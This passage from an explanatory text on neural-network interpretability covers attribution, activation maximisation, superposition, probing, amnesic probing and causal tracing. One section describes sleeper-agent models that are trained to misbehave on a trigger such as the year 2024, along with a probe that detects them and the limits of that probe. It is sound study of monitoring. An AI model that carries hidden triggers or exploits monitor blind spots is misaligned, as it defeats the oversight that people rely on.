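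Many failures didn't fit this format. A usable pair of tokens existed for 17% of failures on GAIA2 (tasks for AI agents), 20% on EvalPlus (programming), 21% on IFEval (following instructions) and 41% on MATH. On three of the benchmarks, the main reason for exclusion was that no single replacement token would have led to a correct answer. The results therefore provide little evidence about errors that build up over many steps.

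Among the usable cases, the scores for the input tokens alone explained most failures on every benchmark except MATH, where many remained unexplained even after Tan and colleagues traced relevance through the layers. In the most common pattern, the model gave too little weight to a relevant part of the prompt. For example, when a prompt asked for a travel itinerary without commas, the smallest model wrote a comma after a few words. The word "commas" in the instruction had not counted against writing one, though it did in a model with 4 billion parameters.

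Deciding what a heatmap explains takes judgement. Before discussing the categories, two annotators agreed in 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark, on whether the attribution explained a failure. After the discussion, they agreed on 88% of 34 programming cases. This higher agreement shows that people can learn to apply the categories consistently, but not that the explanations are correct.

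A masking test on 60 failures gives more direct evidence. Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens one after another until the model no longer preferred the wrong token:

| Method | Average number of tokens masked | Failures where the wrong token lost its lead |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

The scores clearly identify tokens that influence the error, and both relevance methods do so better than the gradient. However, the comparison doesn't include random masking, which would show how easily these predictions change whichever tokens are masked. Moving the model away from one wrong token also doesn't mean it gives the right answer. Masking can only test tokens that pushed the model towards the error, so it can't confirm the most common diagnosis, that the model gave too little weight to an instruction. Testing that would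 require making the instruction more prominent, for example by repeating it, and checking whether the error goes away.

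## Activation maximisation: finding inputs that strongly activate a neuron

Activation maximisation means looking for the inputs that most strongly activate a unit inside the network, unlike input attribution, which explains one of the model's outputs. The user can search a dataset for such inputs or construct them. Erhan and colleagues introduced the constructive approach in 2009, according to *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Karami and colleagues, 2020). Researchers call the constructed images feature visualisations.

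To search a dataset, the user runs the model on every input, records the unit's activation and looks at the inputs with the highest values. In a text model, a unit has a separate activation at every token, so the user reads the passage around each peak. This works on any neural network, but it requires readable activations and a large dataset, which can be unlabelled. If the unit is one of the model's output scores, black-box access is enough. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers inspecting neurons in older text networks by hand found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

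Constructing an input requires a differentiable model and white-box access to gradients. For images, the search usually starts from random noise, so it may need no data. The user computes the gradient of the activation with respect to the input, changes the input slightly in that direction, and repeats this many times while the network's weights stay fixed. The aim is to find

```
x* = the input x that maximises  a(x) − λ·R(x)
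```

Here a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a regulariser that penalises unwanted inputs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without some limit there may be no maximum, as in the example network, where doubling x1 and x2 always doubles h1. Erhan and colleagues fixed the length of the input vector at 1. Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to class scores in the paper that introduced saliency maps, and subtracted a multiple of the input's squared length from the score instead of fixing the length.

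### Two units with the same best input

Suppose the inputs of the example network can take any value between 0 and 1. The gradient of h1 is (1, 1, 0) wherever the unit is on. Starting from (0.2, 0.1, 0.5), nine steps of 0.1 raise x1 and x2 to their limit of 1. x3 stays at its starting value of 0.5, though someone looking at the final input might think that value helps activate h1. For h2, the search can't move from the same starting point, because x1 + x2 is below 1, so the unit is off and its gradient is zero. Starting from (0.6, 0.6, 0.5), it reaches (1, 1, 0.5).

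| Unit | Best inputs | Highest activation | Activation when only x1 is on | Change in y if the unit rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | x1 = x2 = 1, any x3 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| h2 | x1 = x2 = 1, any x3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| h3 | x3 = 1, any x1 and x2 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |

Activation maximisation finds the same best input for h1 and h2, even though h1 raises the output and h2 lowers it. It also doesn't show that h1 responds to either input alone, while h2 responds only to both together. Measuring a unit's effect on the output requires an intervention, as in causal tracing.

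### Why constructed images need a prior

An image constructed without further constraints usually looks like coloured noise. Gradient ascent moves each pixel in whichever direction raises the activation, whether or not the result resembles a photograph. If a unit gives each of 10,000 pixels a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, shifting every pixel by 0.1 in the matching direction raises the activation by 10, though a person sees only faint speckle. Adversarial examples, images altered imperceptibly so that a network misclassifies them, work in much the same way.

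Researchers therefore add an image prior, a constraint that favours natural-looking images. A simple prior penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels. Olah and colleagues (2017) also made small random shifts, rotations and changes of scale to the image before each step, which removes patterns that work only at one exact position. Nguyen and colleagues (2016) used a generator, a second network trained to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic image, and searched for the list whose image most activated the unit. The results can look almost like photographs, but training the generator requires a large set of images.

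A viewer can't tell which parts of the picture come from the unit and which from the prior. For example, a unit might compute 3·x1 + x2, where x1 and x2 are neighbouring pixels. If the input's length is fixed at 1, the best input is (0.95, 0.32), which gives an activation of 3.16 and shows the 3-to-1 weighting. A heavy penalty on differences between neighbours changes the best input to (0.71, 0.71), which still gives an activation of 2.83 but no longer shows the weighting.

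Text is harder because gradient ascent on embeddings ends at vectors that match no token, and replacing each vector with its nearest token may lose most of the activation. Trying every sequence is impossible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens. A search can use the gradient to choose promising token swaps and then run the model to check each one, but it easily gets stuck on gibberish. For language models, researchers have therefore mostly searched datasets for text that strongly activates the neuron.

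### Tests of what people learn from the images

Constructed images ought to have one advantage over photographs. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs alone can't show which of the two a unit responds to, while a constructed image might contain only the eye. Whether people benefit from this is an empirical question. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested it on Inception V1, an image classifier, using the method of Olah and colleagues. (A "unit" here was a whole feature map, averaged over all positions.)

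Ten participants saw reference images that activated a unit very strongly or very weakly. The references were either all constructed images or all photographs. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit strongly. They were right 82% of the time with constructed references and 92% with photographs, and they answered correctly 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 72% with constructed references and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay participants, and units that looked especially interpretable gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones.

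The comparison favours photographs somewhat, because the new images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that users mostly want to explain how a network behaves on natural images. A more serious limitation is that the two new photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's activation range, which makes the task about as easy as it can be.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) set a harder task. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel patch covered. They placed one patch where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered the activation least. They then asked 323 people recruited online which copy activated the unit more.

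| References shown | Which photograph activates the unit? | Which covered copy activates it more? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to chance (50%) | 60% |
| Constructed images | 82% | 67–68% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

Participants could have scored 63% by always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered, so references of either kind added only a few points to what the photograph alone allowed. The two lead researchers scored just 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Fixed-size square patches may cover more than the relevant detail, which limits how well anyone could do. Even so, constructed images did not show their supposed advantage of isolating causes in a task designed to reveal it.

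These studies measure what people can do with a visualisation. Geirhos and colleagues (2023) tested whether the visualisations themselves are reliable. They built networks in which a unit's visualisation showed an arbitrary pattern unrelated to how the unit responded to natural images. They also found that ordinary networks process constructed images quite differently from natural ones.

A small change to the example network has the same effect. Let h1 be ReLU(x1 + x2 + 8·t), where t is the smaller of x3 and 1 − x3. On the eight normal inputs t is zero, so the unit behaves as before. But gradient ascent from (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), where the unit is on, initially raises x3 eight times as fast as x1 or x2. It ends at (1, 1, 0.5), where x3 contributes 4 of the unit's activation of 6. Searching only the eight normal inputs avoids this misleading result, because none of them has an x3 of 0.5.

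Dataset searches can find only what the dataset contains. h1 looks like a detector for x1 in a dataset where x2 is always 0, and like a detector for x2 in a dataset where x1 is always 0. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found this kind of problem in BERT, where a neuron's top sentences from one dataset could suggest a single clear meaning and those from another dataset a different one.

Activation maximisation therefore supports the claim that particular inputs strongly activate a unit. A dataset search also shows that no other input in that dataset activates it more, whereas gradient ascent may have stopped at a lower local maximum. Neither method reveals much about what the unit does over its ordinary range of activation. Borowski and colleagues point out that a feature that produces 70% of the maximum activation may never appear among the results, although it could occur in the unit's inputs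 far more often than the feature that produces 100%.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Some neurons respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. One neuron in Inception V1, for example, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded from such polysemantic neurons that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to study. These neurons also make the results of activation maximisation harder to interpret. If cats activate the neuron slightly more than cars do, the ten highest-ranked photographs may all show cats, and a constructed image may show one concept or a blend of the two. Constructing several images that must differ helps, but may still miss some concepts.

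The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction across several units. Three features can share two units if their directions are 120° apart:

```
feature A = (1, 0)    feature B = (−0.5, 0.87)    feature C = (−0.5, −0.87)
```

If only A is present, measuring the activations along each direction gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, which a ReLU sets to zero. If A and B are both present, they each measure only 0.5. The arrangement therefore works well only when few features are present at once. Another drawback is that the first unit's activation depends on all three features.

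Polysemantic neurons can exist without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. If one unit computes A + B and another computes A − B, both respond to two features, yet there are as many units as features. In either case, no single unit corresponds to one feature. Many researchers responded by training a second model, usually a sparse autoencoder, to re-express a layer's activations as a combination of many candidate features, only a few of them active at a time. (Probing also reads many units together, but looks for a property chosen in advance.)

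### Machine-written descriptions

A large language model has too many neurons for people to read the top passages of each. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used a language model to read passages marked with a neuron's activations and write a short description, such as "references to Canada". Given only the description, the model then predicted the neuron's activations on other passages. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Many descriptions scored poorly. *NeuronScope* (2026) obtains higher correlations on three open models by separating a neuron's different meanings and revising the description after checking it against the activations.

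Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents run experiments on the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe each one. They tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was 95% accurate when the alternatives were random text.
- The researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations predicted from its description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that it was possible to undo.
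- Using the descriptions, agents wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is the weakest of these results. The description "sport" would be accurate enough to distinguish a rugby neuron's passages from random ones, and would fail only if the comparison passages were about football. The substitution test is stricter, because a vague description predicts the wrong activation strength at many tokens, which worsens the model's performance. The third result avoids much of the difficulty with text, because a language model can search for activating inputs while keeping to ordinary language. It also shows that even the top passages in a very large dataset can activate a neuron well below its maximum.

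### The dispute over single neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had given up on neurons by mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and is one of Tigges's co-authors, had helped find the circuit that first persuaded many researchers of superposition. In that circuit, a car feature in Inception V1 seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says no later neuron uses that combination of neurons.

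The same essay attributes the confusing neurons in Inception V1's late layers to the architecture. With later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. A smaller network of this kind had a neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had neurons for particular cars. Under superposition, a network with too few neurons would instead be expected to combine unrelated things in the same neuron.

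Cammarata's evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. A neuron in such a model multiplies two numbers, so its activation can be strongly negative or strongly positive, and the audit treated the two signs, or poles, separately. About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, the OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

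Part of that difference comes from better tools and newer models, and part from how "one job" is defined. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He counts this as one concept that grew, while a stricter reader might count two. The figure also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and Cammarata warns against taking any single score as precise.

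Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also defend neurons, but on different grounds. They look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as at what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it is polysemantic, but in both cases it contributes "John". An automated description based on what activates the neuron didn't mention the name. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

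That 1% is a share of cases and Cammarata's 90% is a share of poles, so they don't measure the same thing. The "John" neuron is a bigger problem for activation maximisation than for the neuron's defenders, because the passages that activate it most would look like a random mixture. The connection between them appears only in the output.

Two other arguments favour neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders provide, so using an autoencoder may not make explanations any shorter. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater. She doesn't expect it in the MLP neurons too, because superposition in both would cause too much interference.

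Other evidence suggests that an explanation may need to include only a small share of neurons. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run, and the model's loss (its error) rose by only 2.9%. They also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3%. If this holds generally, top-activating passages miss less of a neuron's influence than critics feared.

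But this test covered only one model, a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons. It left out one group that is always on. With that group included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, according to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post by the pseudonymous team inneratom-ai (2026). The same post applies the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of non-mixture models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

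These counts are compatible with Cammarata's 90%, which inneratom-ai had yet to test, because a large model could use 286,000 neurons that each have one clear job. With counts this high, though, nobody could read a full explanation of a single token. The team also found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity in two other mixture models came from how the router sorted tokens. Neurons looked almost as selective when the same tokens were grouped with a standard clustering method.

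Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that one purpose of studying model internals is to anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron's top passages come from text that somebody has already collected, so any description based on them may not hold in those situations.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons partly by their top-activating passages and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

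## Probing: training a classifier on internal activations

Activation maximisation studies one unit at a time, whereas probing searches all of a layer's activations together for a chosen property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. Probing can therefore find a property that no single unit represents.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, set out the basic procedure:

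1. Choose a property and label a set of inputs with it.
2. Run the model on each input and record one layer's activations.
3. Train a classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from the activations, without changing the model's own weights.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on inputs held out from its training.

Their probe was linear:

```
probabilities = softmax(W·h + b)
```

Here h is the vector of activations, and training adjusts only W and b. Many later probes add one or two hidden layers, which lets them detect nonlinear patterns.

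Probing requires a labelled dataset, often with thousands of examples, and white-box access to the model's activations. It works on any layer that outputs vectors, whatever the architecture, and doesn't use the model's gradients.

Alain and Bengio trained probes to predict the image classes themselves. In the image classifier ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. Later blocks can't contain more information about the image than earlier ones, because their only input is what the earlier blocks produce. The information instead becomes easier for a linear classifier to use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the raw bytes in the image file, which contain at least as much information but wouldn't warn anyone about the lion.

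### Information that the output does not use

In the example network, suppose the property is "exactly one of x1 and x2 is on". The sum h1 − 2·h2 gives the answer for every input made of zeros and ones:

| x1, x2 | h1, h2 | h1 − 2·h2 | Exactly one on? | y when x3 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | No | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | No | 1 |

A linear probe can therefore classify all eight cases correctly from the hidden layer, but at most six from the raw inputs, because no weighted sum of x1 and x2 separates the two middle cases from both of the others.

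But the output is the same for (1,0,x3) and (1,1,x3). The hidden layer's activations differ depending on whether one or two inputs are on, and the network's last step discards that difference. Someone who saw only the probe's perfect score might conclude that the network bases its output on whether exactly one input is on.

### Is it the layer or the probe?

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn to compute the property from other information in the layer. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a measure of this called selectivity. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a verb. A language model would not have learned these random tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity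 is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

They tested this on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from before transformers took over:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform equally well on the real task, but the largest could have got most of its score by memorising words. Dropout, the usual way to regularise such probes, didn't reliably help.

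Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe predicted part of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may score well partly because individual words are easier to identify from it, and most words usually have the same part of speech each time they appear.

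The measure has a weakness, because accuracy on the random tags depends on the layer being probed as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy dropped substantially when the probed model was untrained.

Untrained networks provide another baseline, and probes on them do surprisingly well. Alain and Bengio probed an untrained digit-recognition network and found that the error rate fell from 8% to 2% through its random layers. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, kept ELMo's trained word vectors and replaced all the weights above them with random ones. A part-of-speech probe on this model was 95.7% accurate, compared with 97.8% on the trained model and 91.3% on the word vectors alone. The random layers help because they mix in information about neighbouring words.

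Voita and Titov's solution is to measure how hard the probe has to work. Suppose two people both have the activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits a first block of labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next, retraining after every block. The total length is

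```
L = t₁·log₂K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1 | activations)
```

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i blocks.

Sending 1,000 yes/no labels uncompressed takes 1,000 bits. If the first 100 labels are enough to train a probe that gives the correct value of each later label a probability of 0.9, the remaining 900 take about 0.15 bits each, for a total of about 237 bits. A probe that needs most of the data before it becomes accurate saves much less, even if its final accuracy is the same.

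On ELMo's word vectors, a large probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so accuracy was misleading. The description length was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Description length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. The part-of-speech labels took 192 kilobits to encode with the trained first layer and 294 with the untrained one.

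### The dispute over complex probes

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. If the aim is to find out how much information a layer R contains about a property T, they argue, the quantity to estimate is the mutual information:

```
I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)
```

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A probe's average loss on held-out data can't be lower than H(T | R), except by chance. The probe with the lowest held-out loss therefore gives the closest estimate of H(T | R), however complex the probe is. On this view, it is also a mistake to penalise probes for memorising, since memorising words is part of knowing a language.

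Pimentel and colleagues accept that, by the same argument, a perfect probe would reveal facts about English but not about the model. Two different sentences almost never produce identical activations, so a perfect decoder could recover the sentence from its activations. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

Their experiments in eleven languages compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Uncertainty about the grammatical relations between English words fell from 4.48 bits to 1.00 with fastText and to 0.45 with BERT. BERT's advantage was 12% of the original uncertainty, the largest in any language. For part of speech, BERT did better in only five languages. Some of its estimated gains were negative, which is impossible for true mutual information, so these powerful probes were still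 far from perfect.

Pimentel and colleagues suggest that researchers define and measure ease of extraction instead. The example network supports this. Its hidden layer has less information than its input, since (1,0,x3) and (0,1,x3) give the same activations. Yet the hidden layer makes "exactly one" available to a linear classifier. A probe with its own hidden layer could score perfectly on the raw inputs, so it would not reveal what the network had done. Simple probes are better for finding out what form information takes, while complex probes are better for checking whether it is there at all, for instance whether a layer leaks a person's gender.

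### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by deleting a property from the activations and checking whether the model got worse at its task. For a linear probe with direction w, the deletion is

```
h̃ = h − (h·w / |w|²)·w
```

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear probe to predict a property, then removes the direction that the probe uses from the model's activations. That probe can no longer predict the property, but a new one may be able to by using another direction. INLP therefore repeats both steps until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label.

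In BERT's last layer, a probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing that information left word prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. Removing fine-grained part of speech cut it to 12%. Across six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was only about 0.09. Six properties are too few to show that probe accuracy and damage are unrelated in general, but the phrase example shows that a property can be easy to decode from the last layer and still have no effect on word prediction there.

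Removing anything from a layer may damage the model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. For fine-grained part of speech, this reduced accuracy to 56%, compared with 12% when they removed the part-of-speech directions. In a second control, they gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final step. If performance recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the loss.

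Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and found that INLP often failed the first control. It took 765 projections to remove fine-grained part of speech, although BERT's vectors have only 768 numbers. Two newer methods remove about one direction per label. Mean projection uses the difference between the average activation for a label and the average for the rest, while LEACE comes with a proof that no linear information about the property remains. Each cell below gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy after removing the property, then after removing as many random directions:

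| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

In the first two rows, INLP did less harm than random removal, so its results are no evidence that BERT uses either property. The newer methods do provide evidence of an effect, but it is much smaller than the original 82-point drop. *LEACE* (2023) found that the effect of part of speech on BERT's predictions is concentrated in layer 11, whereas linear probes for part of speech do best in earlier layers.

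Even a precise removal can mislead. In the example network, mean projection for "exactly one" removes h2, since the average of h1 is 1 whether or not the property holds. The output at (1,1,0) then rises from 1 to 2, because the network uses h2 to compute "x1 or x2". Giving the label back fully restores the output, because "x1 or x2" equals half of h1 plus half of "exactly one". The network would therefore pass the second control, although its output never distinguishes one active input from two.

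Barez and colleagues point out that unchanged performance doesn't prove the information is unused either, since the model may have another copy of it or another route to the same answer. All three removal methods also leave nonlinear traces of the information.

### When a network represents a property

Researchers often describe a successful probe as having found a "representation". Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to propose three criteria that a pattern of activations should meet to count as representing a property:

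- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

A probe that succeeds on held-out data meets only the first criterion. For the second, Harding requires an intervention that makes the property harder for every plausible probe to decode, leaves everything else in the activations unchanged, and worsens the system's performance. The amnesic experiments show how hard it is to leave everything else unchanged.

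The third criterion matters because people want to explain a model's errors as well as its successes. Harding imagines BERT rejecting the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggesting that BERT treated "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some internal state can stand for "verb" when the word is a noun. In the example network, h1 − h2 stands for "x1 or x2". Setting h2 to 2 at (1,1,1) lowers the output to 0.5, as if x1 and x2 were both off.

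Philosophers disagree about the list. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops misrepresentation and objects that Harding's criteria tie representation to one task, which makes the explanations less general. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a different limitation, that most probes find concepts such as "cat", whereas beliefs have the form "the cat sat on the mat". Probes can sometimes decode whole statements too. In 2021, Belinda Li and colleagues trained probes to tell whether statements such as "the chest contains the key" were true in a small fictional world that a model had read about.

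### The Othello experiments

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) followed probing with an intervention in a setting where they knew the right answer. They trained a small transformer on 20 million random games of Othello, in which players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip their opponent's. The model was given only lists of moves, not the board or the rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. When they left all games with one of the four possible opening moves out of training, the rate on test games was 0.02%, so the model hadn't just memorised games.

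The probes classified each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes did badly, with an error rate of 20% at the best layer, against about 28% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer reduced the error rate to 1.7%, but it stayed at 26% on the untrained network. This baseline shows that the more complex probe couldn't work out the board by itself from just any activations.

Li and colleagues then changed the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They repeated the change at each layer from the fourth onwards, let the run finish, and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

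This meets the second criterion much more convincingly than a drop in performance would, because damage can make a model worse in many ways but is unlikely to produce the legal moves for one specific board by accident. The experiment also bears on the third criterion, since the model's subsequent moves fit a different board from the one in the game.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the model's representation of the board is linear, whereas Li and colleagues had concluded that it was essentially nonlinear. The model encodes each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's, so working out its colour means checking whether two facts match. A linear probe can't compute this, just as it can't compute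 XOR. With "mine" and "yours" as labels, simple vector addition was enough to control the model's moves. A probe may therefore fail simply because the researcher chose the wrong description of the property.

The finding extends beyond one small model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, and found similar board features in all of them. Othello has exact rules, so researchers can compute what a model should do after an edit to its activations, but few properties of ordinary language allow such a precise test.

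### Detecting dangerous behaviour

Some uses of probes don't require a causal claim. A company that wants a warning before its model does something harmful needs only a reliable signal, whether or not the model uses the information the probe detects.

Barez and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind by MacDiarmid and colleagues from 2024. It used "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a prompt saying that the year is 2024. The researchers took activations from pairs of prompts in which the assistant answers "yes" or "no" to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" They subtracted the average for "no" from the average for "yes", and scored new inputs by how far their activations pointed in that direction:

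```
score = h · (average h for "yes" − average h for "no")
```

The examples used to build the detector contained neither the trigger nor any harmful behaviour. Even so, the detector scores a randomly chosen triggered input higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one more than 99% of the time.

That transfer from one kind of input to another is impressive, but it may depend heavily on how the models were made. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that triggered and normal inputs lie so far apart in these models' activations that many directions would separate them. Deception that arises in ordinary training might not produce such a large gap.

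The rarity of the behaviour is a further difficulty. Suppose a probe catches 99% of harmful requests, raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. In a million requests, it catches 99 of the 100 harmful ones and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Such a probe is useful for choosing which conversations to examine more closely, but not for deciding what to do about them. (Whether it adds anything to simply reading the text is a separate question, which belongs with the comparison of black-box and internal methods.)

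A probe can also fail when the inputs change, even if the model stays the same. Suppose x2 is always 0 in the data used to train a probe on the example network. "Exactly one is on" then means the same as "x1 is on", and a probe that checks only whether h1 is above 0.5 is always right on that data but wrong at (1,1,0). Similarly, a probe for truthfulness might learn to detect familiarity if the true statements in its training data were also the more familiar ones.

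*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets standards beyond accuracy for claiming that a probe has found what a model believes. The decoded beliefs should also be coherent, so that a statement and its negation don't both come out true, and uniform, so that the same method works across different subjects. The model must also use them. A high score on one set of true and false sentences doesn't test coherence, uniformity or use.

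A probing result establishes that a particular kind of classifier can decode a property from a particular layer, on inputs like those in the test. In the example network, a linear classifier can decode "exactly one of x1 and x2 is on" from the hidden layer when every input is 0 or 1. At (0.5, 0.5, 0), where neither x1 nor x2 is fully on, h1 − 2·h2 is also 1, so the same classifier outputs yes.

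## Causal tracing: restoring internal states to measure their effect

Causal tracing tests whether an internal state affects the output, which a probe's accuracy can't show. It is also called activation patching or interchange intervention.

### The three runs

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing to look for the places where a language model recalls facts. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the procedure has three steps:

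1. In the clean run, the model completes the prompt with "Seattle", and the experimenter records the activations at every layer and token.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model loses information about the subject and usually gives another answer.
3. In the restored run, the experimenter adds the same noise but overwrites the state at one layer and token with its value from the clean run. The model then computes everything after that point as usual.

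The experimenter repeats the third step for each layer and token. If P is the probability of "Seattle" in a run, then

```
total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)
indirect effect of a state = P(restored) − P(corrupted)
recovery = indirect effect / total effect
```

For example, if P is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the restored run, the total effect is 0.8, the indirect effect is 0.4 and the recovery is 50%.

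Causal tracing needs white-box access to read and overwrite activations, but it doesn't need gradients. It works on any network that allows this access, though most published examples use transformers. It also needs a prompt with a known answer and a corrupted version whose token positions correspond to the original's. Corrupting the prompt with noise keeps the positions the same. If the user instead swaps one subject for another, both names must have the same number of tokens, or some states will have no counterpart. Each state is restored in a separate run, so a 10-token prompt in a 48-layer model takes 480 restoration runs.

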